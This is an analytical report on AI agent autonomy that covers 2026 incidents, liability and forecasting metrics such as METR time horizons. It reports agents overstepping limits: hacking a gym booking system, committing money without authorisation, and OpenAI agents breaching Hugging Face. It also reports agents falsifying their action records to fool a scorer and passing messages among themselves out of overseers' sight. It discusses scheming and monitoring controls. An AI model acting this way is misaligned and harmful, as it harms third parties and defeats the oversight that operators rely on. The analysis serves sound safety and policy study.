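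**Misuse.** Anadolu reported that an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 used several AI agents, which found weaknesses and changed tactics when they met obstacles. Researchers called the operation "near-autonomous", but the agents presumably didn't choose the target. Long unsupervised runs make such attacks cheaper because the attacker needs fewer skilled people. Aims a model learns in training can help prevent misuse, since a model that aims to avoid harm may refuse a criminal's orders. Making agents follow every instruction would prevent some conflicts with well-meaning operators but remove this protection.

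An Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a busy Pilates class, and it hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place to move him up the waiting list. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Both requests were harmless, and both agents were trying to fulfil them. A person checking the crucial step could have prevented the harm, provided they did not approve everything by reflex.

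*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the Hugging Face breach as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a human. OpenAI certainly lost control for a while. The agents started exchanging messages on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 July, but the alert that uncovered their activity came only on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed earlier opportunities. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission.

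OpenAI could still end the runs, and began doing so once its staff understood what was happening. A lasting loss of control would require agents that people could not switch off or correct even after noticing the problem. The breach gives one reason to worry about this. Some agents passed on what they had learned before their runs ended, and when OpenAI's repairs wiped out an earlier set of messages, agents soon found another way to communicate. The aim of fooling the scorer could therefore persist in the agents' shared text even if every agent was temporary.

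Responsibility becomes unclear when an agent takes a harmful step that nobody quite authorised. This can happen even when the agent is pursuing an ordinary subgoal, as the attack on Scott Shambaugh showed. If the agent had chosen its own goal, responsibility would be harder to settle, because the operator could plausibly say that the agent was no longer doing the job at all.

### How much danger comes from assigned goals

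Many people who study these incidents think that capable agents are dangerous even when they pursue the goals people give them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent such behaviour and still can't. Models from several companies have behaved similarly, which suggests that the cause isn't a quirk in one company's training.

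Better engineering could solve much of this problem. Operators can give clearer instructions, remove impossible tasks and watch the runs, and in OpenAI's own figures, an ordinary harness and prompt appear to make a large difference. But even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough if people run agents on a very large scale. If one run in 1,000 would cause a serious breach and safeguards cut this to one in 100,000, ten million runs would still lead to about 100 breaches.

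Others argue that the gravest risk comes from agents with lasting goals that oppose their operators' aims. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called such an agent a schemer if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. An agent that only wants to pass a test has little reason to wait for months or hide its intentions once the test is over, but one with a lasting goal has reason to do both and may look safe until people give it more freedom.

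The Hugging Face investigation supports part of this argument. Many agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. Agents with the same skills would have been much harder to catch if they had wanted to stay hidden from OpenAI's staff.

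A lasting goal that conflicts with what people now want is dangerous even if the agent didn't choose it. Anthropic's researchers created the conflict in their experiment by assigning a goal and then changing the company's plans, which could happen in any business that forgets to update a system prompt. The goal's origin matters mainly for fixing it. An operator can delete a goal written in a prompt, but one that came from training may be hard to find, let alone remove.

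A more sceptical view is that the term "rogue AI" misdescribes systems that complete their tasks badly. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that these incidents are alignment problems, in which a system achieves its objective in a way the operator didn't intend. He doesn't think they resemble the science-fiction scenario in which AI rapidly becomes too intelligent for humans to control. He also suspects that AI companies exaggerate their systems' abilities, because "all publicity is good publicity" and alarm could lead to regulation that suits them.

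Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She objected that calling this "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind it.

Schneier differs from Thickstun mainly in giving the incidents more weight. He told Anadolu that people had initially suggested the Hugging Face breach was a marketing gimmick, but that this became harder to believe once similar behaviour appeared elsewhere, including in AISI's tests. He agrees with much of Thickstun's account of motive, saying that the agents "are not trying to be malicious" and comparing them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person didn't want.

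The sceptics are right that neither incident shows an agent abandoning its assignment for an unrelated goal. But Mitchell's description fits the AISI tests better than the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI asked its agents to hack particular pieces of software, not another company. "Completing a task badly" also poorly describes agents that knowingly broke the rules or sacrificed their own tasks for the group. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. "Rogue" is a reasonable word for agents that have escaped supervision, but it is misleading if it implies that they also invented their goals.

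### Liability and oversight

Courts generally hold employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but usually not for what they do on a "frolic" of their own. Yao applies this distinction to AI agents by asking at what point an agent left the task its user had authorised. For example, the man who wanted to attend Davos had authorised the agent to contact people, but hadn't clearly authorised it to buy a sponsorship.

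Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. If a person directs every step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply. If a person and an AI plan together, liability depends on who controlled what and who relied on whom. In the third kind, which Yao calls autonomous drift, the agent changes its subgoals or takes new actions without checking with the user. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic and to strict product liability, under which a producer can be liable without having been careless. Since nobody can sue the agent, drift could shift some liability from the user to the developer.

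An agent can drift in this sense while still trying to do its job, so a court need not decide whether the agent chose its own goal. The court would have to work out what the user authorised and what the agent did, which is why Yao wants developers to keep detailed logs and make agents confirm important steps.

Under California's AB 316, a company or person who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law does not settle how to divide responsibility among those involved. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had trained the models, written the instructions and run the test, so there were few others to blame. Responsibility would be much harder to divide if one company had trained the model, another had supplied the harness and an anonymous user had written the prompt.

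Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks accountability has to rest with people in any case. He told Scientific American that agents are "created by humans and they're tasked by humans". He is wary of passing new laws after every incident, but suggests that clearer civil liability and better monitoring may deal with the immediate failures in testing.

Monitoring an agent that runs without supervision can work even if no one knows where the agent's goal came from. A monitor that blocks an unauthorised attack is equally useful whether the agent is pursuing a higher score or some other goal. OpenAI had systems that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running during these tests. The company estimates that the current version of those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff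 who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Different measures are needed to prevent the aims from forming. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken and for distrusting instructions from unauthorised agents. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved in the intended way. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

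Having an operator approve individual actions does little to correct an aim that came from training, because every other copy of the model may have the same aim. After the breach, OpenAI stopped the runs and also quarantined the internal model's weights.

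## Which kind of autonomy matters for forecasts

Forecasters need to know whether agents are getting better at working unsupervised or at choosing their own goals, even though staff can stop a dangerous agent without knowing where its goal came from. Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from how well agents do assigned work, because researchers know how to measure that. This may be enough to predict what a company will soon be able to delegate. It is harder to predict when AI systems could do AI research without people, because the systems would also have to decide which questions are worth working on.

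### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, two of whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* outlines the steps:

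1. METR assembles a set of software and research tasks that a program can score.
2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, with a harness that lets it use tools.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

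The curve is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

P(success | *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, which can be much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Putting both figures into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.41. With that value, the model would complete about 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours and about 22% of those that take 40 hours. The second figure is a guess because it extends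 the curve well past METR's longest tasks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. Reliability matters a great deal to an operator who wants an agent to run a payroll unsupervised, but less to one who can run the agent four times and keep a result that passes the tests.

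### The latest values

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, which came soon afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts that bound at 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure.

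Estimates of the growth rate differ. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

These differences in doubling time matter when someone extrapolates the trend. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is about two years at seven months per doubling, just over a year at four months, and ten months at 89 days.

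METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Better models will have the same problem until METR adds longer tasks.

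The tasks are also narrow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all of the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of work. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours.

### Why the horizon leaves out the choice of task

METR picks every task and sets the standard for success, so its time horizon doesn't measure how an agent chooses its own work. Two models that succeed equally often on the test have the same horizon, even if one would start a useful project when given no task and the other would reread the same files until its time ran out.

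Automatic scoring further narrows what METR's benchmark measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that such scoring tends to reduce "task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because doing assigned work is a large part of most jobs, and a tool that does a day of it in an hour changes what a company can attempt. But Lee notes that in real workplaces it may be unclear what task needs doing, and that goals may change during a project. METR's tasks leave out most of this.

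Time horizons are good evidence about how long agents will be able to work unsupervised on a clear assignment, but only indirect evidence about their ability to choose assignments. The two abilities may improve together, since a model that can plan a week's work has to make many small choices along the way, but a graph of time horizons can't show whether they do.

### What the laboratories report

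AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research their models do. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

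By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. But "people still set our research priorities", the company wrote, and they also judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents needed help with execution too, and over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

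OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This fits the claim that people make the main decisions, but it is weak evidence by itself. Planning would make up a small share of the output even if agents did all the planning, because deciding to cancel a project takes one sentence, while carrying one out may take a million lines of text.

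Anthropic has a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

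The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Nearly all of the work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
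| 3 | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely and put the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

This scale mainly measures supervision. An agent could reach level 5 on "watch this training run and fix what breaks" without choosing what to train. Epoch AI covers choice in a separate category of tasks, which involve deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. A reader would need the ratings for that category to find out whether agents are taking over the choice of questions, because the headline 26% could have come entirely from coding and monitoring.

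The ratings are also subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and Anthropic compiled its index from its own internal records. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be just the result of generous ratings, but the exact figure is less reliable than the upward trend.

### When the agents had the question but no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people give an agent a research question but no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model built for tables has changed in character.

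Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. It could search the web, but the original findings weren't online. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

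The agents started with sensible ideas, which the authors said resembled their own early approaches, but ran into trouble later. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on limited data, dropped them all within 14 hours, and argued that no good detector of the kind existed. One author called this "a huge leap". When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

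To check whether OpenClaw had caused the mistakes, the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The model made much the same ones, except that it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, so prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the rejections. The choice of model is a bigger limitation, because Anthropic had restricted the AI research abilities of its stronger Fable 5 and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it properly.

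The researchers had already chosen both questions, and each was good enough to support a serious paper. An agent that had to find its own question would have needed more judgement than these agents showed.

Agents do far better when people supply a score as well. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a known performance gap that they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

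### Whether judgement is a separate bottleneck

Researchers often call the missing ability "research taste". It includes choosing problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Anthropic agrees that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, but argues that these gaps may not slow progress much. It says most advances are incremental and come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

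A simple calculation supports part of that argument. If people spend 5% of a project's time choosing its direction and agents make the other 95% ten times faster, the project goes 1 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 6.9 times as fast. However fast the agents became, the speedup could not exceed 20 times, because people would still need that 5% to choose the direction. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI described forming hypotheses as quick and implementing them as slow, so it is plausible that choosing a direction takes a small share of the time.

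But poor judgement wastes more time than people spend exercising it, because a bad idea that takes a minute to think of can take a week to rule out. In one public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. When METR asked contributors where their effort went, most of it had gone into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

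The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, models taste separately for this reason. In the forecasting model it published in December 2025, AI first automates coding, and the group estimates when this will happen largely by extrapolating METR's horizons. Automating research taste is a later stage. In simplified form, the model treats research effort as a product:

*R* = *T* × *X*

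*X* is the number of experiments a company can run in a given time, which depends on computing power as well as labour. *T* is taste, or how much the company learns from an average experiment.

Suppose agents make it possible to run five times as many experiments. If people keep choosing the experiments and *T* stays at 1, research effort rises fivefold. If agents also choose the experiments, but with a *T* of 0.3, research effort rises only by a factor of 1.5, so the company would do better to leave the choice to people. OpenAI says it works roughly this way. Once the agents' *T* approached 1, the company would no longer need people to choose experiments, and the pace of research would stop depending on how many good researchers the company employed.

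An agent that has the standing objective "make better models" and picks an excellent research question has adopted a subgoal, which is different from choosing its own goal. AI systems could therefore automate all of AI research without any self-chosen goals. An agent that chooses to spend its free time drawing sailboats, meanwhile, may have no research taste. The relevant ability for forecasting research is how well agents choose subgoals near the top of the hierarchy.

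There is some evidence that AI models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the answer from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

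Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% result doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The 13-point rise is more informative than the score itself, though with 129 cases it is only about twice the margin that chance would typically produce. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also much easier than choosing what to investigate. Anthropic reasonably suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, but this test can't confirm it.

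Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a broader investigation of Anthropic's progress that METR reported in November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. By a very uncertain estimate, roughly 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, mainly AI that assisted people rather than working fully autonomously.

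If METR is right, research can speed up a good deal while people still choose the questions. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The measure also favours tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. METR had seen no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

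In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that the forecasts rest on tidy benchmarks. He found that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied.

Both could be partly right, since agents that need frequent steering can still make a laboratory much faster. But research without people requires agents to choose well, and neither METR's estimate nor Naam's data measures that directly. An extrapolation that predicts such research within a year assumes that agents' judgement will improve as fast as their execution. The rejected papers are a reason to doubt that assumption, though not a strong one, because there are few of them and models are changing quickly.

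### What a viral demonstration should do to a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a demonstration should change a forecast. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*, it can be written in terms of odds:

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)]

The last term, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

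Let *H* be the claim that by the end of 2028, AI agents will choose research questions about as well as leading researchers do. Suppose a forecaster gives *H* a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. Then a video circulates showing an agent that opened an online shop after its operator told it to start a business. Today's agents can do this whether or not *H* is true, so the forecaster might put the probability of such a video at 0.95 if *H* is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.264 and the forecast from 20% to 21%.

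The video might reasonably change a different forecast. Suppose its makers also published a full log showing that the shop ran at a profit for a year with nobody stepping in. Another forecaster gives a 30% chance that agents will reliably finish month-long assignments by the end of 2028. If such a log is three times as likely if agents will meet that deadline as if they won't, the forecaster should raise that estimate to about 56%.

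Famous cases need a further correction, because people share successes and ignore failures. Suppose a striking success happens in 1% of attempts if a hypothesis is true and 0.3% if it is false. If someone announces a single attempt beforehand and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 3.3. But if 1,000 people try and only the best result spreads, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% if the hypothesis is true and 95% if it is false, so an identical video has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

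### What would move the estimate

A better test of *H* would compare agents' choices with researchers' choices. A laboratory could ask both for research questions that serve the same broad objective, hide who proposed each one, and fund a random selection from each group. A year later, independent experts would judge what the laboratory had learned from each project. The agents would pass if their questions proved at least as valuable as the researchers'. The probabilities below are again invented, and each forecast starts from 20%.

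| Observation | Probability if *H* is true | Probability if *H* is false | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent starts a business after being told to | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Agents pass the test of research questions | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
| Agents fail that test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 15% |

Passing would change the forecast much more than failing, because the forecaster expects today's agents to fail even if later ones will succeed. The test would also take a year, so weaker evidence that can be gathered sooner would still be useful.

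Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and newer models. If the original authors began to accept the results, that would show agents could judge their own work well enough to answer an open question, though not that they could find one. An agent that abandoned a failing approach halfway through and replaced it with a better one would be especially informative, since the earlier agents never did this.

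*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and depends heavily on what companies choose to release. Anthropic could help by publishing separate index results for tasks that involve deciding what to work on. A rise from level 2 to level 4 on those tasks would be a better reason to shorten a forecast than another doubling of the time horizon. If time horizons kept doubling while those ratings stayed flat, forecasters would have good reason to treat judgement as a separate bottleneck.
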